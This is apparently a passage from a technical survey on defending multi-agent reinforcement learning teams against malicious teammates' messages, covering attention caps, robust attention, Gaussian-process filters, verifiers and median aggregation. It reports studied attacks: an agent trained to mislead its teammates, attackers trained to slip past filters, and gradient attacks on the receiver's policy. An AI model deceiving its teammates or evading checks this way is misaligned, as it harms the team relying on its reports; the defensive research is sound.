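An attacker that takes over a teammate the others already depend on may not need a borrowed key. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, counted how often agents used each link under T2MAC, a method that learns which agents should communicate. About 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the communication. These counts don't measure attention weights, but they suggest that training can leave a team dependent on a few senders.

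Including liars in training would encourage the receiver to distinguish them from honest senders, but it could only learn to do so from differences it can observe. If the weight depends only on the key, the receiver can't learn to give less weight to a liar who copies an honest sender's key.

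## Capping and discounting attention weights

A receiver that cannot tell a liar's key from an honest one can still limit the weight it gives any key. A cap sets the same upper limit on every sender's attention weight. A discount lowers the weight of a sender whose message looks unreliable. A cap requires no judgment about who is lying, but it also limits the weight of the honest teammate with the most useful message. A discount can avoid this if the receiver has some evidence of which messages are unreliable.

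### Redistributing the excess

If a receiver simply cuts every large weight down to a cap c, the weights no longer add up to 1. It can pass the excess on to the other messages as follows:

1. Compute the softmax weights.
2. Lower every weight above c to c.
3. Divide the remaining weight among the other messages in proportion to their softmax weights.
4. If this lifts another message above c, lower that one to c as well and repeat step 3.

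With softmax weights of 60%, 25%, 5%, 5% and 5% and a cap of 30%, the first message drops to 30%, which leaves 70% for the others. Splitting that in proportion to their weights would give the second message 44%, so it is capped at 30% too, and the last three share the remaining 40% at 13.3% each.

If $p_i$ is the softmax weight of message i, its final weight is $\min(c, s\,p_i)$, where s is a common factor that makes the total 1. Malaviya, Ferreira and Martins (2018), in *Sparse and Constrained Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, call this the constrained softmax and credit it to Martins and Kreutzer. Of all weights that respect the cap c, these are the closest to the original ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

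To stop translation software from repeating or skipping words, Malaviya and his co-authors capped the total attention each word could receive over the whole sentence. Networks trained this way translated about as well as those with ordinary softmax. On a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation, they scored 29.4 to softmax's 29.5 from German into English, and 20.7 to softmax's 20.4 from Japanese into English. The experiments included no attackers, but the results suggest that a network can learn to work under an attention cap with little loss in translation quality.

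With n messages, the cap must be at least 1/n for the weights to sum to 1, and at exactly 1/n attention becomes the plain average. A fixed cap can therefore become too low when teammates move out of range. With a cap of 0.2 and only four messages, for example, the weights sum to at most 0.8. Malaviya and colleagues solved the equivalent problem by adding an extra entry with no cap, which takes the remaining weight. A receiver could use its own message as this entry, since no attacker writes it.

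In the earlier softmax example, a false report of 10 with a score of 5 raised the aggregate of nine honest reports from 5 to 9.71. With attention weights capped at 0.2, the aggregate rises only to 6.0. The false report reaches the cap at a score of about 0.8, so raising its score further has no effect.

### A bound on one sender's effect

Let a be the weight of one message, v its value, and m the weighted average of the other values. The aggregate is

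$$y = a\,v + (1-a)\,m .$$

If an attacker replaces this message with another that has weight a′ and value v′, and the other messages keep their relative weights, m stays the same and the aggregate changes by

$$y'-y = a'(v'-m) - a\,(v-m).$$

If no value is longer than R, then neither is m, so each difference in brackets has a length of at most 2R. Both weights are at most c, so the aggregate moves by at most 4cR. A different grouping of the terms halves this bound:

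$$\lVert y'-y\rVert = \lVert a'v' - a\,v + (a-a')\,m\rVert \le \big(a'+a+|a-a'|\big)R = 2\max(a,a')\,R \le 2cR .$$

With c = 0.2, one sender can move the aggregate by at most 0.4R. Without a cap, the limit is 2R, the full width of the region of possible values. For a plain average of ten messages, the limit is 0.2R.

The cap can violate the assumption about relative weights. If another message is already at the cap, it may stay there while the uncapped ones lose weight to the attacker, which changes m. The 4cR derivation then no longer applies, but the 2cR bound still holds. When the attacker's weight rises, no other weight rises, so the other weights fall by a total of exactly |a − a′|, which can move the aggregate by at most |a − a′|R. The bound fails if the other messages also change. With two rounds of communication, honest teammates compute their second messages after receiving the lie,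 so 2cR covers only a single aggregation.

If f malicious senders collude, their limits add up to 2fcR. With a cap of 0.2, five malicious senders can hold all the weight, so the cap no longer limits their combined influence. To keep the malicious share of the weight below one half, c must be less than 1/(2f). Since c must also be at least 1/n, this is possible only if fewer than half of the senders are malicious. With ten messages and two malicious senders, the cap must be at least 0.1 and less than 0.25.

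The values need a limit too, because the bound is a product of c and R. In the example, a sender with a weight of 0.2 can raise the aggregate from 6 to 24 by reporting 100 instead of 10. For vectors, R can be large even if every entry is small. If each of 64 entries lies between −1 and 1, R is 8, and one sender with a weight of 0.2 can move the aggregate by up to 3.2. Unlike a guarantee based on κ, the bound does not shrink when honest teammates agree perfectly.

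### A scout under a cap

A cap weakens a lone scout's warning. In the earlier example with ten senders, the scout's report of 1 produced an aggregate of 0.69 under softmax. With a cap of 0.2, the aggregate is only 0.20, which may be too weak for a policy trained with ordinary attention to act on.

The cap does stop a malicious teammate from suppressing the scout's warning by raising its own score to 8. The attacker and the scout each get 20% of the weight, the other eight teammates get 7.5% each, and the aggregate stays at 0.20 instead of falling below 0.01, as it would without the cap.

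But the attacker can also change its report. If the channel allows negative numbers, it can send −1 at the same weight and cancel the warning exactly. On a clear road, it can send 1 with a high-scoring key and produce an aggregate of 0.20, the same as a genuine warning. Lowering the cap weakens genuine and false warnings equally, so the receiver needs a discount to treat the scout and the attacker differently.

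### Discounting by distance

One source of evidence is the content of the messages. Ordinary attention, with weights $a_j$, is a weighted least-squares estimate, because setting the derivative of $\sum_j a_j\lVert v_j - z\rVert^2$ to zero gives the usual weighted average. In *ProTransformer*, Hou and colleagues replace the square with a penalty that flattens out, so that distant values lose their influence. They start from the ordinary attention output and repeat the step

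$$z_{t+1}=\frac{\sum_j a_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\max\!\left(\frac{1}{\lVert v_j-z_t\rVert}-\frac1\gamma,\;0\right).$$

This is the minimax concave weight used in M-estimation, multiplied by the attention weight. The default is three steps with γ = 4, and the network needs no retraining.

The table applies these settings to nine honest reports of 5 and one false report of 10.

| Weight of the false report | Ordinary attention | After three steps |
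|---|---|---|
| 20% (capped) | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 45% | 7.25 | 5.00 |
| 69% | 8.45 | 10.00 |

At 45%, the steps remove the lie completely, but at 69% the starting point is so close to the lie that they remove the honest reports instead. A cap prevents this failure, so the two methods complement each other against this kind of lie. However, together they also shrink the scout's warning from 0.20 under the cap to 0.002 after three steps, because eight or nine teammates who see nothing make it look like an outlier.

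Hou and colleagues tested the method on text, images and graphs. A language model that sorted news articles by topic was right 94.2% of the time, but only 19.7% after an attack that swapped words for synonyms. With the new penalty, accuracy was 93.2% without the attack and 39.2% with it. Accuracy under attack was 24.2% with the Huber penalty, 42.1% with training on attacked texts, and 56.8% with that training and the new penalty combined. The method raised an image classifier's accuracy from 1.8% to 48.1% when attackers could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range.

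The graph test is closer to teammate messaging because each node uses attention to combine vectors from its neighbors. Under the heaviest attack, the method raised accuracy from 56.7% to 66.5%. Unlike a TarMAC sender, none of these attackers could write a key directly.

### Discounting unusual keys

Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, look for outliers among the keys as well as the values. Their starting point is the identity

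$$\lVert q-k\rVert^2=\lVert q\rVert^2+\lVert k\rVert^2-2\,q\cdot k .$$

If all keys have the same length, only the last term differs between messages, so softmax weights are proportional to $\exp(-\lVert q-k\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$ for a suitable σ. Attention then amounts to kernel regression, which estimates the value at a point q from examples, giving more weight to those near q.

Racioppo (2026), in *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator*, uses a similar identity to derive softmax attention as an M-estimator with a bounded penalty. This would make attention robust to readings that disagree with the query, but the derivation starts with each reading as a single vector that is both compared with the query and averaged. TarMAC compares the query with the key and averages the value, so a false value with a well-chosen key is not discounted.

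Han and colleagues add two sets of reliability weights to the kernel regression:

$$\hat h=\frac{\sum_j \omega_j\,v_j\,e^{-\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j \omega'_j\,e^{-\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

The weight $\omega'_j$ is small if key j is unusual among the keys, and $\omega_j$ is small if the key and value together are unusual. Another version, based on median-of-means, draws several random subsets of the messages, computes the average kernel value in each, and applies attention only within the subset whose average is the median.

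In a language test, the attack replaced selected keywords with the string "AAA". With ordinary attention, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 34.3 on clean text to 74.6 on attacked text. With reliability weights based on the Huber penalty, perplexity rose from 32.3 to 55.7. The median-of-means version did best under attack, at 52.1, but slightly worse than ordinary attention on clean text, at 34.7, because it uses only part of the input. Gains on images were smaller, with the best version raising accuracy from 41.8% to 44.5% under a multi-step white-box attack.

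A receiver with nine or ten teammates has very few keys from which to estimate what is typical. A hijacked sender can look typical by copying an ordinary key and value, and a scout looks like an outlier when it is the only teammate that can answer a query.

### Comparing messages from neighboring positions

A message that is unusual overall may be normal for the place it comes from. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) uses the fact that nearby agents have overlapping views and should send related messages. It models this with a Gaussian process, in which the messages from any set of positions jointly follow a normal distribution. The model learns from honest data how strongly two messages should agree, given the agents' relative positions.

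The receiver considers three explanations for each message. The sender may be truthful, or it may be describing either a realistic scene unrelated to its surroundings or a scene that would hardly ever occur. The receiver uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each combination of explanations for all its neighbors, up to an assumed maximum number of liars. Its confidence in a sender is the total probability of the combinations in which that sender is truthful. It multiplies each message by this confidence before adding the messages.

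This simplified example uses single numbers and only the first two explanations. Readings have mean 0 and variance 1, the receiver's own reading is 1, and it initially gives each neighbor a 90% chance of being truthful. A nearby agent's readings should have a correlation of 0.9 with the receiver's. If that agent reports 0.9, the receiver's confidence in it rises to 97%. If it reports −1, confidence falls to about 0.3%. If a scout is so far away that its readings are uncorrelated with anyone else's, confidence in it stays at 90% whatever it reports, because a truthful scout and a realistic liar are equally likely to send any given report. The method therefore doesn't discount a lone scout's report, but it also leaves confidence in a lone liar in the same position at 90%.

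In the first experiment, six agents each saw a 9-by-9 patch of a picture 32 pixels wide and had to decide whether it showed an airplane or a car. One agent could be an attacker. A faulty attacker had no goal, and a naive one had learned to mislead agents without a filter. A cautious attacker kept its messages within the normal range in case there was a filter, and an omniscient one trained against the exact filter in use. The table shows accuracy in percent, and guessing would give 50%. A dash means that a combination has no separate result.

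| Filter | No attacker | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 74.2 | 50.2 | 54.9 | – |
| Rejects long messages | 72.0 | 71.4 | 72.3 | 56.3 | – |
| Checks each message alone | 74.5 | 72.7 | 73.3 | – | 54.0 |
| Gaussian process | 76.2 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 63.5 |

A length limit was enough against the naive attacker but almost useless against the cautious one. Comparing messages with each other stopped both. The omniscient attacker often got past the Gaussian process, but only by sending messages that agreed with those of its neighbors, which limited the damage. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a filter's strength against an informed attacker should be measured by the worst attack that can get through.

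The assumed number of liars affects accuracy here, as it does for the trimmed mean. With eight agents and two cautious attackers, accuracy was 74.8% when the filter allowed for two liars but 57.8% when it allowed for only one. With a single attacker, allowing for up to three liars lowered accuracy only from 76.8% to 75.1%.

The second experiment used the coverage task where Blumenkamp and Prorok had found that a self-interested agent learned to mislead its teammates. Mitchell and colleagues measured how much of the area six agents had covered after 58 steps, the time an ideal team would need to cover it all. An honest team covered 71.9% without the filter and 70.4% with it. A naive self-interested agent reduced the unfiltered team's coverage to 44.5%, about what an honest team covered without communication (45.9%). With the filter, the team covered 64.9%, or 56.5% when the self-interested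 agent had trained against the filter.

Replacing the sum of messages with a coordinate-wise median reduced coverage to 50.9% even with no attacker, because the median also removed most of the honest information. Part of this loss may come from the sudden change of aggregator, since the policy had been trained with a sum.

### Discounting a message's advice

A receiver can also check messages against its own experience. If a message places a target where the receiver has already searched and found nothing, the message is probably false. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in a system called ADMAC. A classifier takes the receiver's recurrent state, its current observation and one message, and outputs a reliability score w between 0 and 1.

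Most policies mix all the messages in a non-linear network, which makes it hard to reduce the influence of just one. ADMAC keeps them separate. Each message produces its own vector of preferences, with one number per action, and the receiver computes

$$u=f_B(h)+\sum_j w_j\,f_M(o,m_j),$$

where h is its recurrent state and o its observation. A softmax over u gives the probability of each action. Yu and his co-authors proved that raising $w_j$ always makes the action that message j favors most more likely, and the one it favors least less likely.

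Suppose a car's own preferences favor driving on over braking by 1, which gives braking a probability of 27%. A message that adds 2 to the preference for braking raises this to 73% at full reliability, but only to 35% at a reliability of 0.2. Because the contributions are added, a liar can't reduce an honest message's share by raising the weight of its own message, as it can under softmax. But the formula doesn't limit how strong a preference one message can produce.

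To train the classifier, Yu and colleagues first trained the policy without attacks, then replaced many of the messages with random or adversarial ones. They labeled a message reliable if it gave the best action an above-average preference. An altered message could therefore be labeled reliable, and a genuine one unreliable, so the score measures whether a message is useful for the decision rather than whether it is genuine.

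The experiments compared ADMAC with undefended TarMAC, a system trained on attacked messages, and Sun and colleagues' ensemble method, which takes the most common action over small groups of messages. Teams of five agents played three games, in which they collected food with matching labels, searched a grid for fixed prey, or hunted treasures that each agent could locate but not collect for itself. The attacks ranged from random noise to a five-step gradient attack, and each message had a fixed chance of being altered. Teams were scored by how long they took to finish.

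Even random noise slowed undefended TarMAC, most of all in the treasure game and least in the search for prey. Training on attacked messages helped against strong attacks but slowed the team slightly when there were none. The ensemble was slow even without attacks, because an agent that follows the majority can't use information that only one teammate has. ADMAC gave the best overall results, and without attacks it was faster than TarMAC in the search for prey. A version with a perfect classifier did better still, so some of the remaining loss came from misjudged messages. Yu and colleagues concede that reliability is hard to judge when a message carries unique information, as a scout's does.

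### Bounded attention inside a verifier

*QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) rescales every key to length 1, so that a long key can't attract attention from every query at once. It leaves the queries unchanged because a query's length determines how sharply it focuses on the best match. On a standard set of photographs, this raised a small image model's accuracy from 72.6% to 73.4%, while three versions that rescaled both keys and queries scored between 71.6% and 72.5%. Rescaling keys only partly defends against a sender that writes its own key. If a query has length 4, a key pointing in exactly the same direction still scores 4 and gets 86% of the weight when nine other messages score 0.

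Herald, the system in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, adds a verifier to each receiver that checks every message before the policy uses it. The verifier predicts the sender's message from past communication and the receiver's own current message. It then compares the actual message with this prediction, allowing for the prediction's uncertainty, and gives the message an initial trust score w between 0 and 1.

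It then uses attention to gather evidence from the other messages. When the verifier examines one message, another message k gets the weight

$$\beta_k=\frac{w_k\,e^{q\cdot k_k}}{1+\sum_l w_l\,e^{q\cdot k_l}} .$$

This formula contains two limits and a discount, and a further limit applies to the values:

- The query and the keys are both rescaled. At length 1, every score lies between −1 and 1, so the best-matching key counts at most 7.4 times as much as the worst-matching one if both messages have the same trust score.
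- The factor $w_k$ discounts messages that already look suspicious.
- The 1 in the denominator lets the total weight fall well below 1. If five messages all have a trust score of 0.01 and keys at right angles to the query, they get less than 5% of the weight between them. Ordinary softmax would divide the full 100% among them.
- A maximum length for the values limits what each message can contribute at a given weight.

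If all five messages have full trust and one key matches the query perfectly while the other four are at right angles to it, the matching message gets an attention weight of 35%. This weight rises when fewer messages arrive, so 35% is not a fixed cap. If the only other message is the receiver's own, and its key is at right angles to the query, the weight is 58%.

The combined evidence raises or lowers the initial trust score. If the final score is below a threshold, Herald discards the message and substitutes a prediction of what the sender would have sent. The threshold is set to 0.5 when training the verifier.

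The tests used a StarCraft battle with six agents in which 90% of genuine messages were lost. Without an attack, the team won 52.5% of games. A white-box attack that changed 10 of a message's 33 fields seriously hurt performance even when only a tenth of the possible messages were false. Resending old messages did the least harm. A separate verifier was trained for each type of attack, and it restored much of the lost performance even when attacks were more frequent than in training. When an attack changed only 10 fields at random, the team sometimes won more often without the verifier, because the other 23 fields were still correct and genuine messages were scarce. The experiments compare the whole verifier with none, so they don't show how much its limits on attention contribute.

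These limits apply only within the verifier. The policy still uses the ordinary softmax attention it was trained with, and Herald changes this only by lowering the weight of Herald's own predictions when it has little confidence in them. A false message that passes the verifier enters the policy's attention without a discount or cap, so its key can still draw most of the weight.

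## Training agents through a median or trimmed-mean layer

A designer can add a median to a team that has already been trained, or train the encoders and the policy with the median in place. Training with the median lets the policy adapt to the median's output. It also changes what the senders learn, because the training signal passes back through the median to reach them.

### Which senders get a training signal

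Training adjusts each encoder according to a gradient, which measures how much the expected reward R would change if a number in the network changed slightly. For entry k of sender i's message, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial m_{i,k}} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial c_k}\cdot\frac{\partial c_k}{\partial m_{i,k}} ,$$

where c is the aggregate. Only the last factor depends on the aggregator. For the mean, it is 1/n for every sender. For the median, it is 1 for the sender with the middle value and 0 for everyone else. For a trimmed mean, it is 1/(n − 2b) for each sender whose value survives and 0 for the others.

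Suppose five senders, A to E, send 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.6 in one entry. The table shows the last factor for each sender. The final column is for a smooth substitute for the median, explained below.

| Sender | Value | Mean | Trimmed mean, b = 1 | Median | Soft median, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
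| D | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.19 |
| E | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Aggregate | | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The factors in each column add up to 1, apart from rounding, because adding the same amount to every message shifts the output by that amount. The median therefore sends the entire signal to one sender without weakening it.

If a higher aggregate would bring more reward, training through the median raises C's value. Once C passes 0.6, D holds the middle value and gets the signal instead. A and E learn nothing from this entry, even if E's observation is the reason that a higher value would be better. (With an even number of messages, the two middle senders get one half each. When values tie, the derivative is undefined and the software has to choose.)

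### Noisy learning, and senders that never learn

Sending the whole training signal to one sender matters more if the same senders keep missing out. If nine teammates are equally likely to hold the middle value, each gets the whole signal one time in nine instead of a ninth of it every time. The average signal is the same, but its average square is nine times as large, so training is noisier and may need more samples. Longer messages spread the signal more evenly. With 64 independent entries, a sender holds the middle value in about seven of them on average and gets no signal only about once in 1,900 steps. With four entries, it gets no signal in 62% of steps.

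A teammate posted where nobody else goes may send extreme values in the same entries at every step. The median or trimmed mean discards those values, so the teammate's encoder gets no training signal from those entries. Sharing one encoder among all agents, as in TarMAC, helps because an update through one sender changes the encoder for everyone. But even a shared encoder can't learn from observations that never produce values in the middle.

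These predictions follow from the gradient alone. Nobody appears to have measured them in a team that exchanges learned messages.

### Redundant messages or private channels

A lone scout's warning is again the hardest case. If eight teammates send 0 and the scout sends 1, the median's gradient for the scout's message is exactly zero, compared with one ninth under the mean, so the scout's encoder gets no signal for improving the warning. A median of nine passes on only what at least five teammates send. Training should therefore favor facts that many teammates can see, and agents might even learn to stay close together so that their views overlap, though this too is only a prediction.

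One sender can also get a fact through the median if the other senders' values balance. Suppose four of nine teammates always send −1 in one entry and four always send +1. The median is then whatever the ninth sends between those values, so the receiver gets it exactly. With 64 entries, a team could reserve seven for each of the nine senders. Training could in principle find such a code if the senders have separate encoders or receive their own identity as input.

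This code would restore the scout's warning but remove most of the protection. If a malicious teammate sends +1 in the scout's entry instead of its assigned −1, the median becomes +1 whatever the scout reports. The (f, κ) guarantee still holds, but it allows a large error because the variance of the honest messages in that entry is now about 0.9. A designer who trains through a median should therefore check whether training has pushed the honest messages apart.

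### Graph networks with medians

The best evidence that networks can learn through these rules comes from graph networks, whose nodes combine vectors from their neighbors. Geisler and colleagues, who proposed the soft medoid, considered existing robust estimators ill-suited to neural networks because many are slow or not differentiable. They noted that a hard median or medoid passes a gradient only to the selected item, as max-pooling does in image networks.

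Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained neural networks through medians and trimmed means. The networks predict a scientific paper's topic from its words and citation links. They first tested the usual weighted mean by trying every possible single-link change for each paper. Adding one false link could change the predicted topic of 80% of papers in the Cora citation network and 85% in Citeseer, while removing one link could do so for only about 14% in either.

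They then trained two-layer networks from scratch with each rule and attacked 1,000 test papers by changing one to five links. The table gives accuracy in percent. The figures for accuracy under attack cover changes to a paper's own links. They are averaged over the five attack sizes, with more weight on the larger ones (Chen and colleagues' score divided by its maximum of 15).

| Network | Mean, clean | Trimmed mean, clean | Median, clean | Mean, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked | Median, attacked |
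|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 13.7 | 30.0 | 30.6 |
| Cora-ML | 86.0 | 85.7 | 86.1 | 19.7 | 36.7 | 37.9 |
| Citeseer | 71.2 | 71.7 | 72.4 | 13.2 | 23.7 | 24.5 |
| PubMed | 85.7 | 85.2 | 86.0 | 7.6 | 25.3 | 24.7 |

These networks learned despite the sparse gradient, and their clean accuracy was slightly higher with the median than with the mean on all four datasets. A paper in Cora has about four links and also counts itself, so it has about as many inputs as an agent in a small team. Five false links can match or outnumber these honest inputs, which helps explain why even the median's accuracy fell to about 31%.

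The table gives less evidence about the trimmed mean than it appears to. Chen and colleagues dropped 45% of the values at each end, rounded down, which leaves only the middle one or two values when there are ten or fewer inputs. Their trimmed mean is therefore identical to the median for most papers, and the experiment doesn't test lighter trimming.

Citation networks also suit the median because papers mostly cite others on the same topic. Honest neighbors therefore send similar vectors, and ignoring one of them loses little information. Every node uses the same learned weights, so no sender has its own encoder that could miss out on training. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a scout with a unique view would learn to report it.

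### Soft medoids and soft medians

A smooth substitute gives every message some weight and lets the weight fall quickly with distance from the center. The soft medoid's weights fall exponentially with a message's total distance to all the others. The soft median, which Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, introduced as a cheaper alternative, uses the distance to the coordinate-wise median $\tilde m$ instead. Before scaling so that they add up to 1, its weights are

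$$s_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert m_i-\tilde m\rVert}{T\sqrt d}\Big).$$

The soft median and soft medoid each output a weighted average of the messages received, so the output stays in the convex hull of those messages. The temperature T controls how quickly the weights fall, and a very large T gives the plain mean. As T approaches zero, the soft median returns the message closest to the coordinate-wise median, not the median itself.

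On the nine distance reports with two false reports of 100, the soft medoid with T = 1 gives 5.06 and the soft median gives 5.02. Both are closer than the ordinary median (5.1) to the average of the honest reports (5.0), because they average over the honest reports and give the false ones almost no weight.

For any finite T, either rule breaks down only when at least half of the messages are corrupted, or five of nine. To see why for the soft medoid, suppose that all n − f honest messages are at 0 and all f malicious ones are at distance p. A malicious message has a total distance of (n − f)p and an honest one has fp, so the ratio of their weights is

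$$\frac{s_{\text{malicious}}}{s_{\text{honest}}}=\exp\Big(-\frac{(n-2f)\,p}{T}\Big).$$

If honest messages are in the majority, this ratio shrinks faster than p grows, so a very distant lie has almost no effect, and a lie at a moderate distance does more harm. With two liars among nine, lies do the most harm at a distance of about 0.22T, where they cause an error of about 0.019T. This error is negligible for T = 1 but is 19 units for T = 1,000, although the breakdown point is the same.

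The soft median also changes what an extreme sender learns. In the five-sender example, E's factor is slightly negative. Moving E's value of 1.6 toward the others increases its weight, which raises the aggregate more than the smaller value lowers it. So when a higher aggregate would help, training lowers E's value. When messages are single numbers, this happens to any value more than T above the output. Similarly, training raises any value more than T below the output when a lower aggregate would help. A smooth rule therefore gives extreme senders a training signal, but that signal can push their values toward the others.

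The factor √d in the soft median reduces the discount on a scout whose message differs from its teammates' in only one entry. If eight teammates send identical messages of 64 entries and the scout adds 1 to one entry, the aggregate for that entry rises by 0.099 with T = 1, close to the mean's 0.111. If messages had only one entry, it would rise by just 0.044. The same tolerance lets a liar shift one of the 64 entries by 0.35 with a false value of 8, whereas the coordinate-wise median would not move.

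### What lower temperatures cost

Geisler and colleagues trained their graph networks with both hard and soft rules. They first used diffusion, which links each node to indirect neighbors, so that a node could combine up to 64 vectors. The table shows the soft-medoid paper's results on Cora-ML. The number of links the attack changed was a quarter of the number in the graph. The last column is for a version of each network that takes a vote over randomly altered graphs. It adds up the shares of papers whose predicted topic is provably correct under attacks of different sizes. A dash means the soft-medoid paper gives no figure.

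| Aggregator | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) | Certification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 82.5 | 62.4 | 1.98 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | – | 2.38 |
| Medoid | 74.2 | – | 4.05 |
| Soft medoid, T = 1 | 81.9 | 65.6 | 4.31 |
| Soft medoid, T = 0.5 | 79.6 | 68.0 | 5.07 |
| Soft medoid, T = 0.2 | 76.8 | 71.9 | 5.60 |

(These networks weight each distance by the strength of the link, so their temperatures aren't comparable with those in the distance example.)

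Lower temperatures made the network more robust but less accurate. At T = 1, the soft medoid reduced clean accuracy by less than one point, while the hard medoid reduced it by eight. The hard medoid's sparse gradient may explain part of that gap. But the hard medoid also discards all but one message when the network is in use, and the soft medoid lost accuracy too as T fell. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from poor learning and how much from lost information.

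The coordinate-wise median lowered the score by two points here but did not lower it in Chen and colleagues' test on the same citation network, possibly because indirect neighbors are less alike. The effect also depends on the data. On Citeseer, the median scored higher than the weighted mean, 72.5% to 70.3%.

In the soft-median paper, Geisler and colleagues attacked Cora-ML with changes equal to 10% of its links. Under their strongest attack, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 67.4% with the weighted mean, from 82.4% to 75.2% with the soft median, and from 81.9% to 76.1% with the soft medoid. The soft medoid needs the distance between every pair of messages, but the soft median needs only one distance per message, so it also worked on a graph of 111 million papers. On that graph, attacks on single papers, with changes equal to a quarter of the paper's links, succeeded about 90% of the time against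 the mean and 30% against the soft median. The saving in distances hardly matters for a receiver with nine messages, which form only 36 pairs.

The number of messages matters more. Geisler and colleagues found that the soft medoid helped more at nodes with more neighbors, and they suspect that a few inputs aren't enough to tell uncorrupted vectors from outliers. Results from nodes with up to 64 inputs may therefore overstate the benefit for a small team.

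The accuracies under attack from Chen and from both Geisler papers also come from attacks computed on a simpler or undefended network. Hou and colleagues found that several defenses, including the soft median, collapsed under strong attacks aimed directly at each network. Such attackers may have to work around missing gradients. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) did this by changing how it computed the soft median's distances during an attack.

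### Direct evidence from teams

No published experiment seems to have trained a cooperative team to act on learned messages through a median or trimmed-mean layer. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* lists two kinds of defense for such messages, those that certify the policy and those that build Byzantine teammates into the learning problem. Lee and Panagou criticize trimmed means, but those average the parameters that agents exchange while learning. Wittner lists robustness under realistic communication as an open gap in the field.

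In the closest experiment, a coverage test, Mitchell and colleagues swapped a median into a trained team without retraining the team. The table gives the percentage of the area covered after 58 steps. In the rows with a self-interested agent, that agent had trained against the aggregator shown.

| Team | Average honest agent | Self-interested agent | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, all honest | 12.0 | – | 71.9 |
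| Median, all honest | 8.5 | – | 50.9 |
| No messages, all honest | 7.6 | – | 45.9 |
| Random moves that favor new cells | 7.4 | – | 44.7 |
| Sum, one self-interested | 5.8 | 15.7 | 44.5 |
| Median, one self-interested | 8.4 | 14.0 | 55.9 |

The median blocked the misleading messages. Honest agents covered almost as much with the self-interested agent present as without it, while under the sum their coverage halved. But the agents gained little from communicating through the median. Without an attacker, the median team was only five points ahead of a team without messages, and each figure varied by about ten points between runs. The median mainly slowed the agents down. When all six were honest, the average agent had still covered 16.4% of the area after 345 steps, the same as with the sum.

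The median discards some information from honest teammates, but a mismatch between training and use may also explain part of the loss. A policy trained on the average of nine messages, each 1 if the teammate saw a hazard and 0 if not, could learn to respond gradually as more teammates saw it. If a median then replaces the average, the policy receives 0 when four teammates report the hazard, as if none had, and 1 when five do, as if all nine had.

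The median may also have shrunk the aggregate. In the original sum, each message has a weight of about one sixth when all six agents are in range. If Mitchell and colleagues took the median of the weighted messages, six identical messages would produce an aggregate only a sixth as large as the one the policy was trained on. Retraining could correct the size and adapt the policy to the median's output, but it could restore lost information only if the senders also learned to encode it differently. Training the same team from scratch through the median would show how much of the 21-point loss remains.

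Sun and colleagues' ensemble method avoids the gradient problem by training the policy on small groups of messages and taking the median or vote over actions only after training. With groups of two drawn from nine messages, every sender appears in two ninths of the groups, so if the encoders were trained along with the policy, a scout would receive a training signal as often as any other sender.

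## Attacks optimized against a known aggregator and policy

In the running example, two malicious teammates cannot move the median more than 0.1 from the honest average. The effect of a 0.1 shift depends on the receiver's policy. A white-box attacker knows that policy, so it can search for the messages that reduce the team's reward the most instead of those that move the aggregate farthest.

### The attacker's problem

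Let B be the set of malicious senders, with at most f members, and let $m_{i,t}$ be the message that sender i would honestly have sent at time t. The attacker replaces these messages with $m'_{i,t}$ so as to solve

$$\min_{m'}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert m'_{i,t}-m_{i,t}\rVert \le \Delta \;\text{ for every } i \in B ,$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The false messages affect the reward only through the aggregate and the action that the policy then chooses. If Δ is infinite, the senders are fully Byzantine. An evaluator can also measure the limit from the honest average, as in the definition of a stealthy message.

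Finding the optimal attack would require planning over a whole run, so most white-box attacks solve a simpler problem at each time step. They define a loss that measures how far the receiver has moved toward a worse action, then follow its gradient back through the policy and the aggregator to the messages. Standen and colleagues do this with projected gradient descent, taking 20 steps of length 0.1 and pulling a message back whenever it moves more than 1 from the original.

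### Decision margins

Suppose a receiver decides whether to brake or drive on by comparing the reward it expects from each. The combined distance is 5.0 without an attack and 5.1 with one. The expected reward for braking is always 7.0, and the table shows three possible situations.

| Situation | Value of driving at 5.0 | Value of driving at 5.1 | Action under attack | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
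| Nearly tied | 6.9 | 7.1 | Drives on | 0.1 |
| Clear choice, low sensitivity | 2.0 | 2.2 | Brakes | 0 |
| Clear choice, high sensitivity | 2.0 | 8.0 | Drives on | 5.0 |

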